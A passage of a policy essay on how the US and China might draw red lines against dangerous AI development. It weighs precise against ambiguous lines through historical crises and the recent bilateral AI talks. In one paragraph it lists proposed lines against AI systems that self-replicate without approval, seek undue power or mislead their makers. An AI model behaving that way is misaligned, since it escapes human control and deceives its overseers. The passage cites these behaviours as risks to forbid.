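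MIRI therefore proposes to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. MIRI acknowledges that its earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits, because it would prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM would police only the last stage.

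### Four ways a line can be weak

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one state draws lines and the other, the challenger, looks for a way round them. The challenger's main tool is the fait accompli, in which it takes something limited without permission and hopes the victim will tolerate the loss. Altman finds that four weaknesses in a line invite faits accomplis. He and Nicholas Miller later applied the idea to nuclear programmes, where a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

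An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from the points on either side. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained that "no nuclear weapons" is an obvious limit in a war, but if the limit is ten, someone will ask why it isn't eleven. He thought the Yalu River made an especially distinctive limit in the Korean War because it was both a river and a national border.

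A line is imprecise if the two sides can reasonably disagree about what breaks it. Israel promised in the 1960s not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it.

A red line that covers only some ways of reaching a goal leaves the others open. In the 1970s the United States worked to stop Pakistan from buying a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs. Meanwhile, Pakistan was building centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

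An unverifiable line leads to both missed violations and false alarms. Before the Gulf War of 1991, foreign intelligence agencies missed much of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of a programme that no longer existed.

#### Reagan's 5% limit

In September 1984, President Reagan set a precisely worded limit in a letter to Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, warning him not to enrich uranium above 5%. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%.

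The 5% limit on Pakistan's uranium enrichment had other weaknesses. Enrichment to 6% would not have looked very different from enrichment to 5%, and because Pakistan did not let inspectors into its enrichment plant at Kahuta, Washington had to rely on intelligence to detect a breach. The limit also allowed more than it seemed to, since enriching uranium to 5% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Pakistan could have built up a stockpile within the limit and left itself only a short final step to weapons grade.

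Pakistan passed the limit within a few years, and American aid continued until 1990. A better-designed line might also have failed, because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Altman and Miller warn against assuming that a weakness in a line caused its violation. Still, the case is evidence against the view that a numerical limit is enough.

### What land seizures show

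Altman has tested his theory on territorial disputes dating from 1918 onward. He distinguishes three ways of taking land: brute force, which is an attempt to conquer a whole country; coercion, in which the owner hands land over under threat; and the land grab, which is an attempt to seize a small part of another state in the hope of avoiding war. He counted 112 land grabs and only 13 successful cases of coercion between 1918 and 2016.

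Altman then asked whether each land grab targeted a grey area, meaning either an island lying awkwardly between the core territories of two states or land where the border itself was ambiguous. He found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 did.

The two-thirds share is suggestive, but it would be unremarkable if most disputed land were ambiguous anyway. Challengers may also target islands for reasons unrelated to unclear ownership, since many islands are small, lightly defended and easy to cut off.

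The data also support the claim that unclear lines invite challenges more strongly than the claim that they cause wars. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) counted 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. He argues that grey areas make it easier to gain something without a fight, so states try it more often. Each attempt still risks war. His latest book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), traces many of the wars since 1945 to seizures that the challenger had misjudged.

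If AI development followed the same pattern, a government that let its labs test an unclear red line would usually get away with it. Occasionally it would not, and against a nuclear-armed rival even a rare mistake could do severe harm.

Altman does not think clear wording solves the problem. He thinks the best protection against a fait accompli is often a tripwire, a small force that a challenger would have to attack in order to advance, like the Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin. The nearest equivalent in AI might be foreign inspectors living beside a data centre, whom its operators would have to expel before doing anything forbidden.

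### Testing some possible AI lines

The table applies the four tests to four places where a government might draw a line. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The ratings are rough judgements, and better monitoring technology could change those in the last column.

| Possible line | Natural stopping point? | Clear what counts? | Covers every route to the danger? | Can a rival check? |
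|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Partly: "no humans involved" stands out, but labs approach it gradually | No: someone must decide how little human work is too little | Mostly: people helped by AI might still get there, more slowly | Barely, without access to the lab |
| A named dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks unaided | Partly: completing a whole task is a natural limit | Only if both sides accept the same test | No: the model may be dangerous in other ways | Only with access to the model |
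| Training compute | No: any figure could be a little higher | Yes, once both sides agree how to count | No: better methods achieve more with the same compute | Partly: chip purchases and power use allow an estimate |
| Data-centre size | No: any figure could be a little higher | Yes, if stated in megawatts of power | No: a developer could use several smaller sites | Largely: satellites can see buildings and power lines |

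None of them passes all four tests. The physical measures are clear and relatively easy to check, but they are arbitrary and leave gaps. Automated research is much closer to what governments fear, yet neither side could say with confidence when it had begun.

Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A number can become a natural stopping point if both countries already use it in their laws. Incompleteness is harder to fix because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A government would have to keep lowering its limit, and each change would reopen the argument about where the line should be.

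Chip production, MIRI's other suggestion, works better in some ways. Advanced chip factories are few, enormous and slow to build, and a ban on new ones would set a natural limit of zero. But it would do little about the chips that companies already own, so a government worried about a project that might succeed next year would need a different line.

### Whether unclear lines caused past wars

People who favour precise lines often cite Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 as wars that clearer warnings might have prevented, but both cases are weaker evidence than they first appear.

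In January 1950, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that included Japan and the Philippines but not South Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June, and Acheson's critics accused him of inviting the attack. Soviet documents released in the 1990s make this harder to believe, because they show that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had been asking Stalin for permission to invade since 1949. The historian James Matray concludes that the speech had little effect on their plans.

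Stalin did worry that the Americans would intervene, and he approved the invasion partly because he had come to think intervention unlikely. A firm promise to defend South Korea might therefore have changed his mind. But Washington could not have stated its line accurately, because President Truman did not decide to fight until after the attack. A government may be equally unsure how it would respond to automated AI research until a rival starts it.

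China's warning that autumn was much clearer. American troops were advancing towards the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. In the early hours of 3 October, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. The limit was precise, and anyone with a map could check whether troops had crossed it. The Americans did so within days, and Chinese armies entered the war later that month.

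American officials received the message but took it for a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador who passed it on. Even if they had believed it, stopping at the parallel might not have kept China out. The historian Chen Jian traces China's entry to Mao's wider revolutionary aims and to preparations that began in the summer, before American troops approached the parallel.

A week before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US ambassador to Iraq, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as his border disagreement with Kuwait. She also said she hoped for a peaceful settlement. Many people have since called her remarks an accidental green light for the invasion.

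Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later denied that his government had understood it that way and said it had expected the Americans to retaliate. Aziz may have wanted to make the decision look less foolish. But Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, also found that Saddam had long seen the United States as an enemy plotting against him. If so, he probably did not think he had American permission, and a blunt warning might not have stopped him.

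None of the three decisions clearly resulted from a misunderstanding about where a line was. China's warning is the most direct example of a problem that precision does not solve, since the Americans knew where the line was but did not believe the threat behind it.

### The cost of drawing the line early

The most serious objection to MIRI's proposal is that it would forbid much harmless work, such as running chatbots or forecasting the weather.

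Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, two of which house dangerous projects. A red line at automated research would forbid only those two, but if foreign intelligence agencies wrongly suspected one in ten of the others, they would raise about ten false alarms. A line based on size would avoid nearly all of those mistakes because anyone could see which sites were too big, but it would also close the 98 harmless data centres.

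An early line therefore reduces accidental attacks but also gives up some of the benefits of AI. MIRI accepts that tradeoff because it expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. A government that mainly expects economic growth and new medicines would probably not. An early line is also harder to enforce through deterrence. MIRI's conditions for deterrence require the threatened punishment to outweigh whatever a rival would gain by crossing the line, and that gain is larger when the line forbids more useful work.

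It is also late to draw such a line. The United States and China already have very large data centres, so a limit much below their present size would already be exceeded when it was announced. The responding state would then have to make its rival give up capacity it already has, which is usually harder than persuading it not to build.

A milder version would allow large data centres but require them to accept inspection. The red line would be refusing to let inspectors in. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets members without nuclear weapons enrich uranium for power stations under inspection. Harmless work could continue, and a refusal would be a single act that everyone could see.

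This seems the most promising answer to the objection, but companies would fear for their trade secrets, and inspectors would still have to tell an automated research project from ordinary computing. Visibility also doesn't guarantee a response. North Korea openly expelled its nuclear inspectors in December 2002, and nobody attacked it.

Another criticism is that policymakers focus too much on what they can measure. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that American debates about Cold War arms control dwelt on loopholes and numbers of weapons while neglecting what the Soviet Union wanted. He sees the same habit in early efforts to find a red line for Iran. By this reasoning, the size of a Chinese data centre would matter less than what Beijing meant to do with it. Intentions do matter more, but they are also the hardest thing to observe and the easiest to misrepresent. A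 government that distrusts its rival may therefore have to rely mainly on what it can count.

### Attempts to agree on shared lines

Scientists and campaigners have tried to get governments to agree on red lines. These would be norms for everyone, without a threat of sabotage, but an agreed definition could also make a state's own warnings easier to understand.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

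It is remarkable that scientists from both countries agreed on such a list, but it would be too vague to guide a government deciding whether to attack. People can argue about what counts as "undue" power or "substantial" help, and a foreign intelligence agency could not check most of the list from outside.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to go further and reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people, including Hendrycks, have signed it. The organisers offered examples, such as a ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, but left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That probably made the call easier to sign, but it postponed the hardest part of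 the work.

Under their ambitious timetable, governments might endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July could produce a fuller list. By December, a UN resolution or a group of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. Even under this plan, the year would have ended with talks about a treaty, well short of the enforceable agreement the campaign had requested.

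The campaign's organisers held six workshops in five countries and found that the same six areas of concern came up each time, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. The Geneva meeting took place, but the next is not until May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

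The closest governments have come to agreeing on precise lines is a statement launched by Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026 and endorsed by 22 political leaders. It asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But the statement is not binding and names no thresholds. The United States and China are not among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

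American opposition has been consistent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, Axios (2025) reported. President Trump told the General Assembly a year later that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States was still willing to deal directly with China, and the two countries reached an agreement on AI incidents that September, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as narrow.

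By 5 December 2026, no international agreement on AI red lines had been reported, and the campaign's timetable had less than four weeks left. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had already moved to a later deadline. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

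## The case for leaving lines partly ambiguous

Governments have not agreed on any precise red lines, and all the candidates have serious flaws, so deterrence may have to work without precise lines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Khoja, a researcher there, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that it can. They were answering critics such as MIRI who say that MAIM has no usable red line.

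Some proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) define deterrence broadly, as shaping how risky a rival thinks an action is. A state can do this by announcing a precise line in advance, by deliberately leaving the line vague, or by communicating regularly. These proponents want MAIM to use all three.

Their first reply to the critics is that MAIM does have a line, which is fully automated AI research. They put more weight on their second, that a line can deter without being exact. It does need some content, and they agree that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone. But two governments could start with a rough line and narrow it through talks, by explaining how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks fail, early and limited sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

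Suppose an American lab is handing more and more of its research to AI. Beijing objects privately, gets no answer and disrupts one experiment, which sets the lab back a week. If Washington can tell who disrupted the experiment and why, it would learn that Beijing cares enough about automated research to take a risk over it, and would find out where the line is with little harm done.

Hendrycks and Khoja think such pressure would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The state would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and if it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

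### Power grids and "reasonable" behaviour

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a vague line that works is the one protecting the American power grid. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that no rival wants to find out where the line is.

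The absence of a blackout is weak evidence that the nuclear threat deterred an attack on the grid, because a rival would gain little from causing a blackout in peacetime. The threat also did not deter preparations for an attack. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict.

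A blackout is also easier to deter than AI progress because millions of people would notice it within minutes, whereas automated research may have no obvious start. An AI lab also benefits from each step towards the line, so it always has a reason to go a little further.

The second example comes from law. Many laws require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and they still affect behaviour. A driver in fog knows to slow down even if no statute gives a speed for fog. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast this with tax law, which they describe as unusually fragile because it does without such standards. That overstates the difference, since American tax law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses. It also lets courts disregard some transactions that have no real purpose except to save tax, which supports their broader point that people look for loopholes in exact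 rules and a vaguer standard can close them. A lab could keep a training run just below a numerical limit much more easily than it could get round a ban on unreasonable risks.

Drivers can accept a vague standard largely because a court decides afterwards whether someone was careless, the penalty is usually limited, and earlier cases give other drivers an idea of what to expect. The United States and China have no court over them and no body of past cases on AI sabotage. The state that felt threatened would itself decide whether the other had behaved unreasonably, and then punish it.

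### Whether a vague threat would restrain the leader

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a more detached assessment in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He reviews the arguments for and against MAIM, treating the United States as the leader in AI and China as the potential attacker. One reason to doubt that China would act is the lack of a clear red line. The United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs so gradually that China never saw a sudden change to react to.

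Delaney offers two replies to this objection. First, Russia doesn't know exactly what its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot them down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Second, China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate before the conflict grew.

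The NATO example shows the drawbacks of ambiguity as well as its benefits. In November 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian jet that it said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds, and the pilot was killed. In September 2025, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out. Uncertainty about NATO's response may have kept Russia from doing something much worse, but it has not stopped the small violations.

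Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- if so, a 60% chance that China will take hostile action that delays American AI by at least six months;
- if both are true, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. These are one author's judgements, and another informed person could reasonably choose very different numbers. They also don't isolate the effect of unclear lines, because the second figure reflects other doubts, including China's fear of escalation and its hope of catching up by copying American models.

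The same figures also imply a 17% chance of a worrying outcome that the 25% doesn't include, in which a Chinese sabotage campaign succeeds and the United States refuses to accept it. There would be a 42% chance that China delays American AI by force, and the United States would not back down in two-fifths of those cases.

### Unclear lines and unclear consequences

A threat can be vague about what would trigger a response or about what the response would be. NATO's founding treaty is fairly clear about the trigger and vague about the response. An armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, but each member has promised only to take "such action as it deems necessary". A government that threatened to bomb its rival's largest data centre if AI became "too dangerous" would make the response clear but leave its rival unsure how to avoid it.

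The earlier worked example suggests that vagueness about consequences is safer than vagueness about tolerance. An advancing state that knows its rival's tolerance stops there even if it doesn't know how harsh the penalty would be, because any response would cancel its gain. When it knows the penalty but not the tolerance, the chance of a response is 40%. This result depends on the advancing state being sure that some response will come. The responding state may also prefer to hide its tolerance despite the greater danger, because a cautious rival would then stop sooner.

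Leaving the consequences of a violation vague gives a leader more freedom. A leader who has promised an air strike must either order it or break the promise, while one who has promised "serious consequences" can choose something milder. The rival also can't work out what response a violation would bring and decide that the violation is worth it.

This ambiguity conflicts with the MAIM plan to make the ladder of responses known in advance. A government could partly reconcile the two by ruling out its most extreme responses, such as attacks on cities, without saying which lesser ones it would use.

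#### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Altman, whose work on land grabs supports the case for precise lines, also used declassified documents to study eleven red lines from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He found that the states drawing the lines often did best when they made the demand clear but left the consequence vague.

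On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. His warning described the forbidden weapons reasonably well but did not commit him to an invasion or an air strike. When American spy planes found the missiles in October, he could still choose a naval blockade.

The warning did not keep the missiles out, partly because it came too late. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had approved the deployment months before, and it was already under way. Kennedy also had less freedom to choose his response than the vague wording might suggest. On 16 October he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said it would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would be dangerous.

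A dataset Altman cites on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000 gives his combination some broader support. About 74% of the threats were specific about what the target had to do, and these succeeded more often than the others. Only 47% were specific about the consequences. He treats the figures as suggestive, and threatening a trade embargo is much less dangerous than threatening a nuclear power.

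Altman also argues that a state can gain from leaving a violation of its line unpunished, although people often assume that it simply loses credibility. In his account, the violator fears retaliation for a short time afterwards, and the state can use this fear to win concessions in exchange for holding back.

On 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. American officials had planned to respond to such an attack by destroying the missile site responsible, but Kennedy held off. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the president was under pressure to return fire and that little time remained. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day. Fear of an American attack was only part of the reason, since Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. This is also evidence from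 a single crisis, and Altman suggests that leaders who are very afraid of nuclear war may choose their words with unusual care.

#### Syria in 2013

President Obama's warning to Syria was vague in both ways. In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, he said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a red line and change his "calculus". By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale. The administration responded by promising the rebels more help. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's estimate.

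Obama prepared air strikes but then asked Congress to approve them, and Congress seemed likely to refuse. Before it voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed, and about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country by the following summer.

This looks like one of Altman's brief chances to bargain. The threat of bombing, though doubtful, helped bring about a disarmament deal that bombing itself probably could not have achieved. But the deal did not hold. Syria used sarin again in April 2017, and critics of Obama still blame his decision not to strike for damaging American credibility. The case also shows the danger of a phrase like "a whole bunch", which left room for smaller attacks, though it isn't known whether Syria's leaders read it that closely.

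A government that discovered a forbidden AI project could try a similar bargain and offer to refrain from sabotage if the rival let inspectors in. But it might have less time to reach a deal, because an automated research project, unlike Syria's chemical weapons, might become more powerful every week while diplomats talked. The rival could accept talks simply to gain time.

### Taiwan and ambiguous promises

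The best-known policy of strategic ambiguity concerns Taiwan, which China claims. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty obligation to fight for it and has traditionally refused to say whether it would. President Biden said several times that it would, and each time officials insisted that the policy had not changed. Much of the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond, since everyone would recognise a full-scale invasion.

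*Constructing International Security*, by the political scientist Brett Benson, traces the policy to a crisis in 1954, when Chinese Communist forces began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government in Taiwan still held. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but left unclear whether it would defend the islands along the coast, which the two governments could add later if both agreed. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, called this "deterrence by uncertainty".

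The results were mixed. The Communists did not invade Taiwan, and the Nationalists kept Quemoy. But in January 1955, weeks after the signing, Communist troops seized Yijiangshan, one of the islands the treaty did not name. Thomas Schelling thought the ambiguity weakened the American threat, because an adversary who sees a loophole has less reason to believe the rest of the threat. Benson acknowledges that the long peace between China and Taiwan may have causes unrelated to the American promise.

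President Eisenhower had a particular reason to be vague, because a firm promise to defend the coastal islands might have encouraged Chiang to provoke a war with the mainland and drag the United States into it. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on a member. In 74 the parties promised help unconditionally, and in 139 they promised it only if an outsider started the conflict. The other 46 were ambiguous because they committed the parties to one another without automatically obliging them to intervene. He argues that leaders often choose vague terms to deter an enemy and restrain an ally at the same time.

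Two states threatening each other's AI programmes have no ally to restrain, so Benson's main reason for ambiguity doesn't apply to their red lines. It may, however, apply to the promises they make to their own companies. If Washington vowed to retaliate against any sabotage of an American lab, the lab might spend less on security or take less notice of Beijing's warnings. A vaguer promise would give it more reason to be careful.

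### Limited attacks as messages

The riskiest part of the case for ambiguity is the idea that early sabotage can clarify a line. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, so the victim need not know who carried out the sabotage. This is plausible if the aim is to make people expect ambitious projects to fail. But Washington can't learn from an unexplained failure that it has crossed a Chinese red line. Engineers may blame faulty software, or investigators may blame Russia.

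AI could make it harder to identify who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced systems could imitate another country's coding style and communications. If China were responsible, it could remove the doubt by admitting it, but that would make the attack harder for the American president to ignore. A private admission would leave both governments more room to settle the matter, as long as it stayed secret.

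Even a correctly attributed attack could lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This is essentially the same threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a success for ambiguity. If it deters China from attacking American infrastructure, it may also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre, because nobody has said whether a data centre counts. The vague American threat would then weaken China's threat of sabotage. China might also misjudge the risk and go ahead with sabotage it considered minor. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack could seem more aggressive than its planners intended.

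The start of a crisis may be an especially bad time to use force to send a message, since neither side may yet understand how the other will interpret its actions. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) takes this point from earlier research and compares each side's opening moves with the replies in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019.

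They find that states are more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes are low, perhaps because nobody expects a border clash to become a total war. A limited attack meant to make an opponent back down therefore seems more likely to work when the opponent knows the attacker has a lot to lose. By this reasoning, Chinese sabotage would be more likely to make Washington back down if American officials understood that Beijing feared for its survival. If they thought Beijing only wanted to protect its companies' profits, they would be more likely to hit back.

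Beardsley and colleagues call this result speculative, and it was the opposite of what they had predicted. They also counted only violent military action, which would probably exclude most cyber sabotage. One of their predictions that the data did support was that when a state with a large military budget begins a crisis without violence, its opponent is more likely to respond without violence too. So China could probably start with a stern warning without seeming weak.

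Messages also take time to send, understand and answer, and how much time a government would have depends on how fast automated research would go, which is disputed. A government with a year to spare could disrupt one experiment, wait for a reply and try again, but if it had only three weeks, it might have to choose between a heavy attack and none.

### Whether the threat itself makes a crisis more likely

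In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object more broadly that neither side could tell when the other's AI had become dangerous, so each would watch the other with near-paranoid suspicion. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if no one had named the policy, but announcing a readiness to sabotage could still increase the danger. If Beijing adopted such a policy, American engineers would have more reason to suspect China whenever a training run failed, and American officials more reason to prepare retaliation.

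Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. This argument is weaker against sabotage meant as a warning, which might need only one target. He also thinks a state might respond to the threat by racing to finish before its rival could strike.

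Mazarr's view rests on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and arrive in some fields well before others, so that no single advance gives one country complete dominance. If he is wrong, a rival state that tolerated each step might wait too long to respond.

Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and disperse, hide and fortify their own so that they are hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want to make the AI industry more resilient without slowing it down. A state that could survive an attack would have less reason to panic, and its rival would have less to gain by striking first. But hidden data centres are harder to monitor, and Hendrycks and Khoja would regard some fortification as a sign of hostile intent. If China buried its data centres to make itself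 safer, American officials might conclude that it was preparing to cross a red line they had never clearly defined.

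## The case for graded responses and direct talks

A red line, whether precise or ambiguous, presupposes a single point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable. In a September 2026 article for the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), Liu Chong argues that no single line can separate safe from unsafe AI for long. Liu prefers several levels of risk matched to several levels of response, and a vocabulary that both countries share. CICIR is a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so foreign analysts look to its articles for hints of official thinking. But Liu's article is one scholar's view and doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

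Any single red line is likely to become outdated. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a model may be better than any human at finding software flaws and still be poor at planning research. The danger also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has, and both can change after its release. A commentary in China-US Focus therefore suggests that a joint committee of officials and outside experts keep a list of warning signs and update it regularly.

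The MAIM ladder already grades the responses, but most of its rungs are attacks, and it has only a loose description of what would set them off. Grading the danger as well leaves room for responses that do no damage. For automated research, a scheme might look like this (the levels are invented):

| What the rival's AI does | What the worried government does |
|---|---|
| Writes most of a lab's code under close supervision | Raises the subject at the next regular meeting |
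| Runs whole experiments, while people choose the questions | Asks for a written explanation |
| Chooses the questions too, while people check the results | Asks for a pause and a visit by inspectors |
| Designs and trains its own successors without human approval | Treats the project as a threat to national security |

Each level needs a boundary, however, and governments can argue about every one. Suppose a rival's true progress is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and a government always estimates it five points too high. With a single line at 80, the government responds too early whenever the true score is between 75 and 80, and the response does $100 billion of damage. With lines at 20, 40, 60 and 80, each adding $25 billion of damage to the response, it makes mistakes four times as often, but each mistake does a quarter of the harm, so the average harm is the same.

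Graded responses replace a rare large mistake with more frequent small ones, which doesn't by itself reduce the overall harm from mistakes. It is an improvement if small responses are less likely to start a war, and if the two governments can clear up one misunderstanding before the next, which requires ongoing talks.

### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold official talks on the dangers of AI. The first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally regards any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

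Biden and Xi nevertheless reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons in Peru that November. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to begin a new intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

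Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first meeting of the new dialogue in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Linking AI to trade gave it a place in talks that both governments wanted to continue, but also tied it to the dispute over tariffs and chip sales that had derailed the Geneva talks.

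Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. Both governments then announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China respected the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus, as World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reported. Chinese official accounts have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

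The difference could matter in an emergency. If "super intelligence" is just another name for AI, the two texts cover the same incidents. But an American lawyer who gave the term its older meaning could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident", and that Washington therefore had no duty to report it.

Unofficial talks offer a model for settling such questions. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security since 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). A shared glossary would help the two governments tell real disputes from problems of translation.

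### Whether the November round took place

The Chinese statement promised another exchange in November, and the American one promised one "by November". Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations and reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the September talks had been short of time, so the two sides had left the details for November. It said they would need to decide which risks counted as major, which incidents each side had to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report.

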